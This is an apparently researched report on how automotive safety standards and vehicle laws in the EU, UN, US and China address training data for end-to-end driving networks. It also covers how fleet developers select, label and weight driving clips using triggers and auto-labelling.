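ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a form ISO uses to release a text ahead of a full international standard, and it adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 moves the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and the tools. An outline by the functional-safety consultancy exida (2025) lists separate clauses for data and for verification and validation.

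*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes the requirements of the standard's data clause. Hawkins lectures at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee responsible for the standard. The developer must define a lifecycle for the datasets used in development, from gathering to maintenance, and revise the datasets when the deployed system shows a weakness. The developer must also identify the properties that make data safe to use, analyse how shortcomings in the data could violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and ensure traceability "between the dataset requirements and the AI safety requirements".

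This last demand is weaker than data-to-domain traceability because it connects one list of requirements to another. A developer could meet it without knowing the conditions in which a car recorded any given clip. The clips become relevant when the developer checks whether the dataset meets its requirements.

Hawkins shows the whole chain for a camera component that detects stop signs. The vehicle-level analysis sets how many signs the component may miss per 1,000 miles. This leads to a requirement to detect signs correctly in 95 per cent of frames that have one within 80 metres. Engineers translate that into a score of at least 0.90, across a list of conditions, on a measure that combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. The data requirements come last. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera, the signs must be ones found on British roads, and each drawn box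 must enclose the entire sign. The data must also contain the same number of samples of every sign in the British regulations, and it must include samples for "each viable combination" of the listed conditions.

The list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants the conditions present for all classes of sign. Pairing each combination with each of the 43 classes in his dataset gives 74,304 cells, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images. Even if half the combinations were impossible, the remaining cells would average 1.4 images each. Hawkins instead checks how the features are distributed, finds too few samples of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

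The images come from German roads and a different camera, and were not collected for this car, which will drive in Britain. Hawkins removes the signs that British roads don't have and merges some rare wildlife warnings into one class to restore the balance. The British regulations define far more than 43 signs, so the set cannot contain equally many samples of each one. In this worked example, which is meant to teach the standard, the specification came before the selection of data but apparently after much of the collection, and the data met two of the five requirements only loosely.

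In Hawkins's approach, people who took no part in development assemble the verification set. They add images of the extremes of each condition and of combinations that drivers find hard, such as fog with an obscured sign in low light. Hawkins advises against balancing this set the way he balances the training data.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, turns ISO/PAS 8800 into pass-or-fail checks. It lists nine properties that a safe dataset needs, including completeness, representativeness, independence and traceability. One sample requirement is at least 10,000 training and validation images, all fully annotated, so a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails. The engineers want reviewers to confirm that 10,000 is statistically adequate for the domain, but they give no calculation that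 would show it. Although they present the framework as one for end-to-end driving, this requirement is for semantic segmentation, the perception task of labelling every pixel by the kind of object it belongs to. Such a rule can't be applied to a planning dataset whose only labels are recorded paths, because it has no image annotations to count.

### ISO/TS 5083

ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, covers the design, verification and validation of a whole vehicle with an automated driving system. Like a PAS, a technical specification ranks below a full standard. The document gives guidance for the safety case of the complete system and treats a learned component as one contributor among many. ISO/PAS 8800 is the ISO document that covers the data behind that component in detail. An assessor cannot determine from whole-vehicle guidance what a training set should contain, though an end-to-end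 developer might find that level more natural because its requirements end up there anyway.

### The demands against a fleet-scale dataset

The verdicts in this table are for a hypothetical developer with tens of millions of clips that software selected on board customers' cars. The main label is the recorded path, and the system is built on a pretrained vision-language model. The standards don't discuss such a case in these terms, so the verdicts are judgements.

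| Demand | Main source | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider incomplete or biased training data and argue that the risk is acceptable | UL 4600 | Can be met as written | The developer chooses the form of evidence |
| Shrink the known and unknown hazardous areas | ISO 21448 | Can be met as written | It concerns driving behaviour, and any data that improve it will do |
| Trace dataset requirements to safety requirements | ISO/PAS 8800 | Can be met as written | It connects two sets of requirements; individual clips need no condition label |
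| Specify the data before collecting them | ISO/PAS 8800 | Can be met by a substitute | The developer can write the specification later, filter the existing clips by it and adjust the selection rules |
| Representativeness | ISO/PAS 8800 | Can be met by a substitute | Selection favours unusual moments, but a random sample of ordinary driving can measure the skew |
| Label quality | ISO/PAS 8800 | Can be met by a substitute | People can audit a random sample; a path label also needs a check that the driving was good |
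| Test data independent of the driving recordings | ISO/PAS 8800 | Can be met as written | The developer can keep whole districts and periods out of training |
| Test data independent of the pretraining data | ISO/PAS 8800 | Cannot be met | The developer seldom knows everything the pretrained model saw |
| Gap analysis for listed conditions | ISO/PAS 8800 | Can be met by a substitute | Software can tag clips for rain or darkness, with some error |
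| Samples for every viable combination | Hawkins's example for ISO/PAS 8800 | Cannot be met | The combinations multiply faster than anyone can verify them |
| A managed lifecycle for every dataset used in development | ISO/PAS 8800 | Cannot be met for a bought-in model | Another company gathered the data and holds the records |
| Version control of the data | ISO/PAS 8800 | Can be met as written | Storage systems can record each version and what changed |
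| Analysis of what a data change affects | ISO/PAS 8800 | Can be met by a substitute | The developer has to retest the whole car, because one network serves every condition |

Representativeness is easier to achieve than it looks. Hawkins wants training data to contain more of the rare cases than ordinary driving would supply, and a rule on the car that selects which clips to save produces such data. But if the developer keeps only the selected clips, nobody can tell how common those cases are in ordinary driving. Saving a small random share of all driving as well would solve this.

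A random split is not enough to make test data independent of training data. Abbaspour and colleagues consider independence violated if neighbouring video frames appear in both sets, or if both sets come from the same streets in the same weather. They report that the training and test sets of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, overlap geographically. When researchers separated the sets by location, the scores of systems that draw road maps from sensor data fell significantly. A fleet can avoid this overlap more easily because it covers enough places to reserve some entirely for testing.

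### Coverage of every combination

Sorting a whole fleet's recordings into Hawkins's 1,728 combinations would not be enough for a network that drives the whole car, because that list fits only a sign detector. The conditions that matter for the whole-car network include everything that could change how it should drive, and nobody has a finite list of those.

Smaller datasets with far more manual labelling don't meet the demand either. Abbaspour and colleagues graded the public sets KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset on evidence for the nine properties. All three got only partial marks for completeness and representativeness, because their publishers call the data diverse without stating coverage targets or comparing the data with an intended domain. All three got full marks for traceability, but Abbaspour and colleagues define that as others being able to reconstruct how researchers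 used the dataset. A safety case that cites those marks could mislead a reader who expects traceability to mean a link to the operating domain.

Tagging a fleet dataset would still allow gap analysis for single conditions and perhaps for pairs, which is roughly what Hawkins checked in practice.

### Data that another company gathered

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a lifecycle for the datasets used to develop the AI system. On a plain reading, this includes the data behind a pretrained model, which shaped the weights just as the driving clips did. A carmaker that adapts such a model cannot run safety analyses on pretraining data it has never seen.

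Hawkins's example contains a small version of the same problem. To save computation, his developer starts from the weights of a network used in an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes and has the developer log the choice and its justification, but he applies none of the five data requirements to the truck network's training data. He thus treats the pretrained weights as a design decision, which needs a justification, and not as a dataset, which would need a lifecycle. This is defensible for one truck detector, since an engineer could presumably ask the truck team about the data, but much less convincing for a model trained on a large part of the public internet.

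The supplier's paperwork would be of limited help to the carmaker. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning changes the weights, so any validation of the pretrained model lapses and the developer has to produce new proof for the finished one. They add that the assumptions behind a learned system sit in its training data and architecture, where no document states them. The carmaker therefore inherits the supplier's assumptions without being able to rely on the supplier's evidence. Testing the finished model can expose some of these assumptions, but only in situations that the test team thought to include.

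### What a change in the data affects

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend a V-model for datasets, in which each requirement on one side has a matching check on the other. They say one benefit is that developers can analyse precisely what any change to the dataset affects. This works in the taxi example, where losing 60 fogged clips affects one cell and the requirement behind it. But they also note that retraining makes verification difficult because it can unpredictably affect properties that engineers have already verified, and they cite the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Both points hold for a small detector, where the developer can analyse the change on paper and then repeat a manageable set of tests. For a network that does all the driving, analysis on paper can do little to narrow down which tests to repeat.

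The practical substitute is to repeat the full set of tests after every retraining. The amount of testing then depends on how often the developer releases software, whatever the size of the change, and fleet developers aim to retrain continually. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that safety evaluation has to keep pace with agile development without losing rigour, and they leave the methods for doing so to future research.

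### How the standards' authors answer the criticism

Several critics say the standards assume an orderly development process that modern systems lack. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the vehicle's acceptable risk has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component, which is not the case for Level 3 systems. The stop-sign example depends on that breakdown, and an end-to-end network has no sign detector to which the target could apply. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, add that ISO/PAS 8800 defines a lifecycle but does not specify the safety requirements that an AI system must meet. Ullrich and colleagues thought automotive standards paid less attention to data than general AI standards did, but they published a month before ISO/PAS 8800, whose data clause addresses part of that complaint.

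Standards writers have responded mostly with examples and concessions. UL's *Intent and key principles* calls UL 4600 technology neutral, and because the standard demands an argument, it does not need a designed dataset. UL also describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. In Hawkins's example, a developer may start from data and weights made for another purpose, provided that it writes down requirements, checks the data against them and fixes the shortfalls. This is reasonable for 52,000 images that people have labelled, but not for clips that nobody has tagged, because the check against requirements is missing there.

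Simon Burton, also at York, concedes the most. Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, identifies him as convenor of the ISO committee on safety and AI for road vehicles. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue that gaps in assurance must close before autonomous AI systems can reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They analyse why safety arguments for autonomous AI systems remain uncertain and propose extensions to the usual methods, which they say "may go some way" to reducing the gaps when combined in one framework. In an earlier report, *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) attributed the uncertainty to complexity that emerges when highly automated, AI-based systems work in an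 open environment, and found it especially marked for the hazards that ISO 21448 covers.

If Burton is right about the open environment, a designed dataset never closed the gap either, since nobody can fully specify an open road. A German rail project gives some support to this. Zeller and Schnitzer describe the safety argument its engineers built for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. The engineers had methods for handling biased data, wrong labels, poor representation and bad splits between training and test data, but they could not demonstrate reliable behaviour in corner cases, even for this one function.

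Even with Burton's point, the two kinds of dataset differ. With a designed dataset, the uncertainty is about conditions that nobody listed, while an untagged fleet dataset adds uncertainty about the listed ones, such as heavy rain at night.

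## What do vehicle and AI laws ask of training data?

Carmakers must obey the law to sell their cars, whereas standards are voluntary. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer than any other law to requiring the classical link between training data and operating domain. It sets quality rules for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, but it does not apply directly to cars.

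### Article 10

Article 10 requires a system's provider to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. The provider must document where the data came from, how it prepared and labelled them, and what it assumed they represent. It must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to close them.

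For the driverless taxi, this would come close to the gap analysis of the classical method. A company that had recorded all its driving in Arizona and wanted to operate in Hamburg would have to consider German signs, dense cycle traffic and November rain. But the article doesn't specify how much data is "sufficiently" representative, just as Rabe's formalism doesn't specify a value for n. It also allows a provider to meet the criteria with several datasets combined, and doesn't require the provider to trace conditions to clips. A developer with tens of millions of untagged clips could probably comply by having software tag a random sample, much as it could under ISO/PAS 8800.

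### Why the Act leaves cars out

Driving software would normally count as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside check before sale. But Article 2(2) makes an exception for products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I. These include the two main EU regulations on approving motor vehicles, 2018/858 and 2019/2144, and laws on aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. These sectors already had their own approval systems, and EU lawmakers chose to use those. For cars, therefore, little of the Act applies beyond the classification rule and the articles that amend the older laws.

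Through those amendments, Article 10 can influence vehicle rules indirectly. Article 107 adds a paragraph to Regulation 2018/858 that requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, into account when it adopts delegated acts (rules that supplement or amend parts of a law) about AI safety components in vehicles. Article 109 does the same for implementing acts, which set uniform technical detail, under Regulation 2019/2144.

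Article 109 is probably the more important of the two. It now qualifies the Commission's power under Article 11(2) of Regulation 2019/2144, which the Commission used to adopt its existing rules on driverless vehicles. The next time the Commission revises those rules, it will have to consider Article 10. But it could do so and still conclude that testing the vehicle serves the same purpose, and it has no deadline for a revision.

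The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) dates the amending law to 27 July and gives two new deadlines. The first, 2 December 2027, is for uses that the Act lists by name, such as screening job applicants. The second, 2 August 2028, is for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Neither deadline creates a duty under Article 10 for carmakers.

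### The EU's driverless rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the binding rules in Europe. It covers driverless vehicles in only three uses: within a predefined area, on a predefined route between two fixed points, and for parking in predefined facilities. The law thus limits the operating domain before the manufacturer has listed any weather or road types.

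The manufacturer applies for type approval, in which a national authority checks a vehicle type before it goes on sale. The manufacturer describes the operating domain in an information document and explains how it selected its test scenarios. These must include critical scenarios, and the regulation lists heavy rain and low sun glaring into the cameras as examples. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than manual driving would pose in comparable services and situations within the operating domain.

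The information document fits modular cars better than end-to-end ones. It calls for the main functions of the system and an outline of the software, for example as a block diagram. For a single network, the diagram would be one box, which gives the assessor as little information as the one box in a fault tree. The headings on the system's description, functions and safety concept do not mention training data, but one calls for the means by which "the realization of ADS logic is determined" (ADS stands for automated driving system). A truthful answer for a learned driver would have to describe the training, though the heading doesn't specify how much detail to give.

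The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, before the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, so Article 109 did not yet apply to that amendment.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Many countries take their vehicle rules from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body known as WP.29. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two parallel texts because the countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, who recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company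 AUTOCRYPT, explains that these countries write the GTR into their own law and can enforce it through self-certification or national approval.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force at the end of 2026. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

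Both texts measure a system against a competent and careful human driver, and they contain few fixed tests. According to a session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are on the road. The law firm Sidley makes a similar point in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which contrasts the safety case with a single performance metric.

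Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of Regulation No. 185 that tie this safety case to the operating domain. The manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures. It must explain how its selection gives "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement. Assessors check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the claims. The safety case counts as robust only if the tests reasonably cover foreseeable conditions in the intended area, including conditions at and beyond the edge of the domain.

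Foretellix sells software that measures this kind of coverage, and its claim that "miles driven is not evidence" goes further than the paragraphs it quotes, which list real-world testing as one of three sources of evidence. Its main point holds, though, because a manufacturer that reports 10 million test miles without showing which parts of the domain they covered has not met the requirement.

The manufacturer still chooses the metric and the target. The taxi's developer could divide its domain into the 165 cells of the earlier example or into 40 coarser ones, which would be much easier to fill. An assessor has to decide whether the choice is reasonable, but the quoted paragraphs contain no number to compare it with.

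All of these paragraphs concern test coverage. The regulation's annex defines coverage by how well the scenarios include the driving situations needed to validate the requirements. Engineers may measure it on the test inputs or on the abilities the system shows in the tests. A developer that knows almost nothing about its training data could satisfy the quoted paragraphs with a broad enough set of tests.

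### What the UN left for later

The drafting group put end-to-end AI on its list for a second phase of work, which is due to produce proposals by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues papers from these UN meetings, summarises a Japanese proposal of October 2026 on how to begin. Japan wants the group to identify the problems with end-to-end systems, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. It is concerned that outsiders can barely see how the network reaches a decision, that the network's behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Knowing the training data would help investigators, but the summary does not mention training data.

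In the same month, the Netherlands proposed requiring an "AI management system", a set of company processes covering the data lifecycle, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. An authority would check how a company handles its data, but not whether particular data match a particular operating domain. The proposal's title describes it as bridging the gap between AI and current open norms, which suggests that the Dutch government thinks the existing texts leave something out.

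The Dutch proposal would also avoid a new approval for every updated model. According to another paper in the catalogue, which describes the current position more strictly, systems under these rules do not learn on the road, and each retrained version needs fresh validation and assessment and a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. Fleet developers' costs depend heavily on which approach authorities adopt. If authorities stop re-approving each model, developers' own processes will have to detect when retraining has made a network worse in heavy rain.

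Britain is considering whether a supplier could get a driving system approved as a separate unit, so that carmakers could install it without repeating every assessment. That would suit a carmaker using someone else's foundation model, but the British paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Both problems would be worse if the supplier had itself started from another company's pretrained weights.

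### Driver assistance

Supervised systems such as Tesla's come under different UN rules, mainly Regulation No. 171 on driver-control assistance systems. Because the driver remains responsible, much of the regulation is about keeping the driver engaged and explaining the system's limits. Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. In September 2026 a WP.29 working party adopted changes to both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the changes align the two regulations' provisions on continued compliance and revise those on safety management.

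In practice, an end-to-end system is easier to put on the road when a driver supervises it, because much less then depends on the training data. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026, according to the Japanese trade publication @IT (2026). Denmark, Belgium and other countries followed, while Sweden and Finland raised concerns at an EU committee meeting in June. A system trained on data from an enormous fleet can therefore reach European customers before regulators have settled how to assess end-to-end training for driverless cars.

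### The United States

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes vehicle safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and the agency can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. The federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection. Driving systems don't need federal approval, so there is no approval process in which a regulator could ask about their operating domain or training data.

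A company needs permission in advance if its vehicle lacks equipment that the standards require. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA cleared Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels once state and local authorities agree. In ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that Zoox's plans had "no data behind the promises", meaning evidence that the vehicles are safe on public roads. The dispute was about evidence on the finished vehicle, and training data did not come up.

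Because the American system relies on catching problems afterwards, it needs good records of what happens on the road. The same report notes that most companies do not tell the government how many miles their automated vehicles drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says this makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate.

On 31 July NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance. A paper the agency sent to the UN group lists possible chapters, including the safety case, system capabilities, advanced testing methods and data governance. The data governance chapter could cover training data.

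States decide who may operate on their roads. Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required prior authorisation for commercial driverless services, as @IT reports. Under the Texas law, the company itself makes claims about the vehicle's behaviour, stating among other things that it can obey traffic laws and reach a safe stop if its driving system fails.

### China

China controls automated driving through permits that spell out much of the operating domain. In November 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and three other ministries opened a pilot programme for cars at Levels 3 and 4. In December 2025 MIIT approved the first two Level 3 models. A Changan car could drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on named roads in Chongqing, and a car from BAIC's Arcfox brand could do so at up to 80 km/h on named roads in Beijing. Permits this narrow make the domain easy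 to test and, in principle, easy to compare with training data, since an inspector could ask how many clips came from those roads.

In February 2025, MIIT and the market regulator tightened their oversight of advertising and software updates for supervised systems. That September, MIIT published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, planned to take effect in January 2027. It would again require track and road tests of the finished car.

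Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to keep "important data" from cars inside the country unless they pass a security assessment. This category includes video of a car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates. A foreign developer may therefore be unable to add its Chinese recordings to its global training set. The rules can cause a gap in training coverage, but they don't require anyone to measure it.

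China also helped lead work on the UN's global technical regulation (GTR), according to the Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If China writes the GTR into national law, its manufacturers will face the same demand for test coverage.

### Proof about the data or proof about the vehicle?

None of the vehicle rules described here expressly requires proof that training data match the operating domain. They require evidence about the finished vehicle or, in parts of the United States, little more than the company's word. Training data can still come up in some of them:

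| Regime | Main evidence the developer gives | Where training data could come up |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety concept and tests in scenarios from the operating domain | The description of how the driving logic came about; Article 10, after a future revision |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | Safety case with targets for test coverage | An audit of the safety management system, or an argument the developer chooses to make |
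| UN Regulation No. 171 | Tests and evidence that the driver stays engaged | An assessor's questions |
| US federal law | The manufacturer's own certification; a petition for an exemption | An investigation after something has gone wrong |
| Texas | Statements about what the vehicle can do | Nowhere obvious |
| China's Level 3 permits | Tests for named roads and speeds | An assessor's questions; rules on storing recordings |

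The strongest call for more comes from the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental organisation linked to the OECD that has no power to impose its recommendations. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), which the ITF based on an expert meeting held in January 2023, recommends that developers collect and handle training data in a "transparent and verifiable way". It also argues that public authorities need metadata, meaning records of the data's origin, quality and collection date. However, it says only that governments should encourage developers to keep such records.

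In an example close to the taxi's problem, the ITF report says that an AI trained in the dry western United States may need additional validation before it drives in snow or heavy rain. The proposed remedy is more testing within the operating domain, so even here the proof comes from testing the finished vehicle, and the authority uses the data records to decide where to look. This is reasonable because even a full grid of training clips is only indirect evidence. A regulator that insisted on one would push developers back towards small, hand-labelled datasets without knowing whether their cars would be safer.

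However, testing alone leaves two problems. One is that it cannot show why a system fails. The ITF describes a comparison of eight pedestrian detectors, which on average missed children 20 per cent more often than adults. It points out that the cause could be the models, the training data or both.

The other is whether the tests are independent of the training data. The ITF warns that manufacturers may overfit to known scenarios and recommends that authorities keep changing and randomising them. This recommendation works for tests the authority runs. Under the UN rules, though, much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, and an assessor who cannot search the training set cannot confirm that the test scenes were new to the network. A regulator could require such a search, at least of the developer's own driving data, without requiring the training data to match the operating domain.

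## How do car fleets choose the data a model learns from?

Cars with a full set of sensors produce far more data than anyone can afford to send and store, so onboard software saves clips of a few seconds, according to rules called *triggers*, and discards the rest. An assessor who searched a fleet developer's driving data would therefore find only what the cars had kept. After the upload, the developer also sets sampling weights, which determine how often training uses each clip. Classical developers specified a dataset by listing conditions and sending cars out to find them. For a fleet developer, the triggers and weights are the specification, whether or not anyone chose them with an operating domain in mind.

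When a trigger fires, the car uploads a clip. Software labels the clip, and the developer adds it to the training set. The retrained model then goes back to the fleet, where its remaining mistakes set off triggers again.

### What makes a car save a clip

*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) divides triggers into those that judge a moment of driving by itself and those that compare it with data the developer already has. The last column of this table is an inference from how each trigger works, since nobody has measured it.

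| Trigger | Fires when | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on a signal | Braking or acceleration passes a threshold | A near miss in which nobody braked |
| Driver takeover | The supervising driver overrides the system | A mistake that the driver did not notice |
| Silent running | A model without control of the car plans a different path from the one the human drives | A hazard that both the model and the human overlook |
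| Requested content | Image software finds, say, a cyclist in snow | Whatever the image software fails to recognise |
| Novelty | The scene differs from a learned reference for normal driving | A dangerous scene that looks ordinary |

In silent running, usually called shadow mode, a model plans a path from the live camera images while a human drives, and software compares the two. If the human slows for a pedestrian and the model would have carried on, the car saves the clip. A disagreement does not show who was right, because a human may also slow to look for a parking space. Developers also use shadow mode before a release. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe replaying fleet driving with the new model and ranking its paths for safety and comfort.

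*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an engineer request clips in ordinary words, such as pedestrians in urban rain. A large language model translates the request into a trigger, a short formal text of true-or-false tests that the car's software runs. In one example, the car checks the trigger twice a second, or about once every 8 metres at 60 km/h. These triggers were more consistent and ran faster than code the same model wrote freely, and they detected about as much.

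People can also read and audit the formal text. But it relies on an ordinary object detector to recognize a "person", so the trigger will not fire for a pedestrian the detector misses, no matter how precise the request is.

### From clip to training example

An uploaded clip comes with the car's path and perhaps the name of the trigger. Developers add other labels mostly by software, a step called auto-labelling. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper from the electric-car arm of the Chinese company Xiaomi, breaks the process into four steps:

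1. Software turns the car's path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "decelerate".
2. It picks the frames where the action changes.
3. Rules use lanes, traffic lights, speed limits and the gap to the car ahead to propose what the driver was doing and why.
4. A VLM refines the proposal and writes an explanation, which people then correct.

Xiaomi uses the corrections to improve the driving data and the labelling model. The second step misses moments when a driver fails to react to a pedestrian, because the car's action doesn't change. Something else has to flag those moments for the labellers.

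Abbaspour and colleagues note that errors in automatic labels are hard to predict, which makes human review slow. They therefore check the labels with a second set of models. This catches many errors with less human review, but if both sets miss a pedestrian, the training data still shows empty road there.

The developer then decides how much each clip should count. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, combine common selection ideas in one score:

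V(s) = w_r · R(s) + w_u · U(s) + w_d · D(s)

R is the physical risk in scenario s, U is the model's uncertainty about the scenario, and D is its distance from the existing training data. The developer chooses the three weights w. The score changes as the model learns, because U falls once the model handles a situation well. Xu and colleagues present the formula as a summary of the field and do not test it. The formula would give a low score to a hazard that the model gets wrong with high confidence, since U would be low, and R would be low too if software calculated the risk from the objects it had detected.

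When retraining the model, Xiaomi mixes the corrected clips with a sample of older data, because a network trained only on its latest failures can lose abilities it already had. Testing the updated model then reveals the next set of failures.

### What Tesla, Waymo and Rivian disclose

Tesla trained version 12 of Full Self-Driving on recordings from a fleet of millions of cars and used drivers' interventions as a training signal, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Interventions are easy to collect but ambiguous, because the driver may have prevented a crash or merely wanted a different lane. Nebot and Berrio Perez do not list Tesla's triggers for collecting data, explain how it separates these two cases or say what share of driving it uploads.

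The amount of driving is unclear. One source puts it at "tens of billion miles" by early 2026, while Abbaspour and colleagues write that Tesla's data engine had taken in over 9 billion. These totals probably count miles driven under supervision, so they give little indication of how many miles reached the training set.

The American electric car maker Rivian equips its vehicles with an Autonomy Data Recorder that uploads "important, interesting events", according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, who do not say how Rivian defines these. A recorder that saves hard braking and one that saves unfamiliar weather would both match this description but produce very different datasets.

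Waymo publishes more about its own loop. Its driverless cars have nobody on board to take over, so it relies on the automated Critic. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the Critic examines the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and tens of billions in simulation, looking for unsafe or illegal driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Riders and local communities report further problems. Waymo sorts the relevant data with auto-labellers, retrains the model, tests it in simulation and then puts it through a safety review.

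The post does not give the Critic's thresholds, the weight of a flagged clip in training, or the share of bad driving that the Critic misses. The last omission matters most because Waymo derives the Critic and the driving system from the same foundation model, while warning that without a discerning Critic the driving system risks "grading its own homework". If the model misjudges a scene in both roles, the Critic will not flag it. Riders' reports are independent of the model, but a passenger reading a phone will not notice that the car passed too close to a cyclist.

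### The 400 events a trigger misses

Suppose a pedestrian hidden by a large umbrella steps in front of a car once per million kilometres. A fleet that drives a billion kilometres will encounter this about 1,000 times. An engineer writes a trigger with a *recall* of 60 per cent, meaning that it fires on 60 per cent of the events the engineer wants. The developer receives about 600 clips, three times the minimum that the taxi's developer set for a cell, so the dataset appears to have enough examples.

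The 400 missed events are probably not random. If the trigger depends on the car's own detector, it fires when the umbrella tilts and the pedestrian's legs show, but not when the umbrella covers the whole outline. In that case, the 600 clips mostly show pedestrians the network could already partly recognise, while the 400 missed events include those the car is most likely to hit. Dividing 600 by 0.6 gives the right number of events but no information about what the missing ones looked like.

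The developer also has to estimate the trigger's recall, which is 60 per cent in this example. One method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times. Suppose that a second trigger catches 500 of the 1,000 events. If the two triggers work independently, both will catch about 300 of the same events, and 600 × 500 ÷ 300 gives the correct total of 1,000. If they tend to catch the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones, they might both catch 450. The estimated total then falls to 667, and the developer wrongly concludes that the original trigger catches 90 per cent of events.

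Developers can remedy unrepresentative clips by collecting a random sample of driving, which does not depend on what any model detected. They can also use the sample to estimate *exposure*, or how often cars meet each condition in ordinary driving. For example, if a fleet drives a billion kilometres and uploads a random 0.1 per cent, the developer gets a million kilometres. If 0.5 per cent of all driving takes place on urban main roads at night in heavy rain, the sample would contain about 5,000 km of such driving, enough for a good estimate of how common it is.

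For the umbrella, however, the sample contains one event on average and has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. To measure the trigger's recall to within ten percentage points, the developer would need about 92 randomly sampled events, which means uploading footage from 92 million kilometres, or 9.2 per cent of all the driving. People would also have to watch the footage, because an auto-labeller may overlook the same pedestrians as the trigger. A small random sample can correct the developer's picture of weather and roads, but it will find few rare hazards. To find those, the developer needs triggers that do not rely on the car's perception, such as a human driver's sudden swerve.

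### Evidence that selected data help

Selection still improves performance in the situations it targets. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They used ONE-Drive, a dataset of about 4 million driving examples (30,000 hours) from a project involving the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, and sorted the examples into 23 types. In a set of 2 million examples, they increased the number from two types that the model handled badly while keeping the total constant. Judging by their labels, both types involve moving between main and side roads. The study measured error as the average distance between the model's planned path and the path the human drove.

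| Type | Examples in the training set | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change at a side road | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 |
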